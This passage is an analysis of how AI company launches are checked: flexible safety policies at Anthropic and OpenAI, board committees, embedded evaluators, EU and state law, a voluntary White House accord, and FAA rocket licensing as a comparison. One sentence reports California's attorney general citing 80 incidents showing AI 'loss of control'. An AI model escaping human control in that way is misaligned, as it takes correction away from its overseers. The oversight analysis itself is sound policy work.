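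Critics reply that a rule works only as a warning if its owner can change it under pressure. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argues that Anthropic could have written the condition in from the start. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* favors the framework's new structure but objects that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The exceptions for rivals also let each company cite the others' risks as a reason to go ahead, and all of them then do. Under OpenAI's version, the safeguards can't fall below the rival's, but this makes the least careful developer's standard the minimum for everyone.

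The best answer to the critics is that a company may break a rigid promise. Anthropic says the situation it feared, in which one developer stops while others race ahead without protections, had not yet arisen when it dropped its pledge, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the pledge in that situation. A company with a flexible policy can also be more cautious than the policy requires. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research future ones. Its shares had started trading only 11 days earlier, so the decision was probably difficult.

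But Anthropic can end that pause as freely as it began it, and investors may want it to. The critics' best reply to the point about bad thresholds is that a company can separate correcting a rule from deciding on a launch. It could apply stricter rules at once, and looser ones only to models whose training starts after it has published the change. The company could then still correct its mistakes, but it couldn't clear a model for launch by loosening a rule the week before. None of the three policies contains such a delay.

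### Board committees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own thresholds would allow the release, so management can't avoid a halt by changing a threshold.

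The committee has less power over the rules than over releases. Under OpenAI's framework for legal compliance, at least seven officials or groups, from the Safety Advisory Group to the general counsel, may propose changes to the rules, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the committee "for oversight", which is not the same as approval. The Foundation also owns a large share of OpenAI, so its directors have a financial reason to want successful launches. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any case in which the committee stopped a launch.

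The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and can elect board members. For an ordinary launch, the two executives decide and then inform the board and the Trust. The board can instruct or dismiss the chief executive, but the policy does not require a launch to wait for the board. The Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, a review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. The outside reviewers have 30 days, and the board and Trust may finish their own review before then.

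### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company without being its employee. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their findings. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the evaluators can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may remove material such as customer data and some details of a model's design.

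OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. Apollo Research's terms appeared earlier. METR had proposed a broader survey, but it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, where it will set its own priorities. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and thezvi notes that Transluce may not publish results about models that only staff use. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares it to contract work.

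In September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. thezvi and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired think the November terms fall short. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, they can talk only to certain people, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI presents the work as a first phase and says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it designed the rules with the assessors' input to balance access with security. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would cover how test results affect release decisions, which is much closer to the launch gate.

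No evaluator at either company can stop a launch, but evaluators can make it embarrassing for the company if they publish in time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work. This right is valuable because it lets readers distinguish a test that found no problem from a question that OpenAI did not let Apollo answer.

Funding can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in it and don't depend on it. But in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such work, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding it. An evaluator whose new business depends on being welcomed by AI companies has a reason to be lenient with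 them.

### Governments and the White House accord

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, it has been able since August 2026 to demand documents, test a model and request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need permission to release a model, so the Commission would usually intervene only after launch. Its powers also cover only the European market, so it could not easily stop a training run in Texas, for example.

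California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their own safety frameworks. A company that ignores its framework therefore breaks the law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. However, a company can generally avoid a violation by loosening its framework first, provided it publishes the new text with a justification within 30 days.

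New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a bill forbidding the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated a version closer to California's. Even under the original bill, the developer would have judged the risk before launch, and the state could have sued afterwards.

A court can block a launch in response to a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But courts are slow, and a judge would be ruling on harm that had already happened.

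The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that ensures the company fixes any problems. The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". A committee with a duty to see problems fixed could reasonably claim the right to delay a launch, but each company decides whether to grant it. The US government also reviews new models, but Axios reported in August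 that these reviews were voluntary too and that the details were not public.

### A launch that needs a licence

A private company in the US may not launch a rocket into space without a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The operator must show that the launch is expected to cause no more than one death or serious injury among the public per 10,000 launches, and that no individual bystander faces a risk above one in a million. The operator can't change these limits, but the FAA may grant a waiver if that is in the public interest and does not endanger public safety. The licence requirement is therefore a legal block that the FAA can override from outside the company.

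| Who | Block a launch beforehand | Inspect | Fine | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Yes | Yes | No | No known duty |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Within agreed limits | No | Yes, with some redactions |
| European Commission | No prior approval; can have a model withdrawn | Yes | Yes | A list of models that pose systemic risks |
| California | Only through a court | Receives reports | Through a court | Yearly incident summaries from 2027 |
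| White House accord | No | Through an auditor the company chooses | No | No known duty |
| FAA, for rockets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Licences |

Even this block is not a hard interlock, because the FAA cannot physically prevent a launch. In December 2020 SpaceX asked to exceed the permitted public risk for a test of a Starship prototype. The FAA refused, and SpaceX launched anyway. The agency did not fine the company, but probably hurt it more by suspending all tests at the site that could affect the public until SpaceX had investigated and the FAA had approved its corrections.

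A similar licence for AI models would be harder to write, because nobody can calculate the expected casualties of a new model the way engineers can for a rocket, from where its debris might fall and how many people live there. A regulator would have to judge a safety case instead. It would face the same uncertainty as the company's own reviewers and know less about the model, but none of its revenue would depend on the decision.

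Speed is another difficulty. The FAA has up to 180 days to decide on an application, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after withholding its predecessor. The FAA addresses this with a licence that can cover many launches over up to five years. The operator must apply again before making any change that matters for public safety, so it has an incentive to call a change minor. A team updating an AI model has the same incentive.
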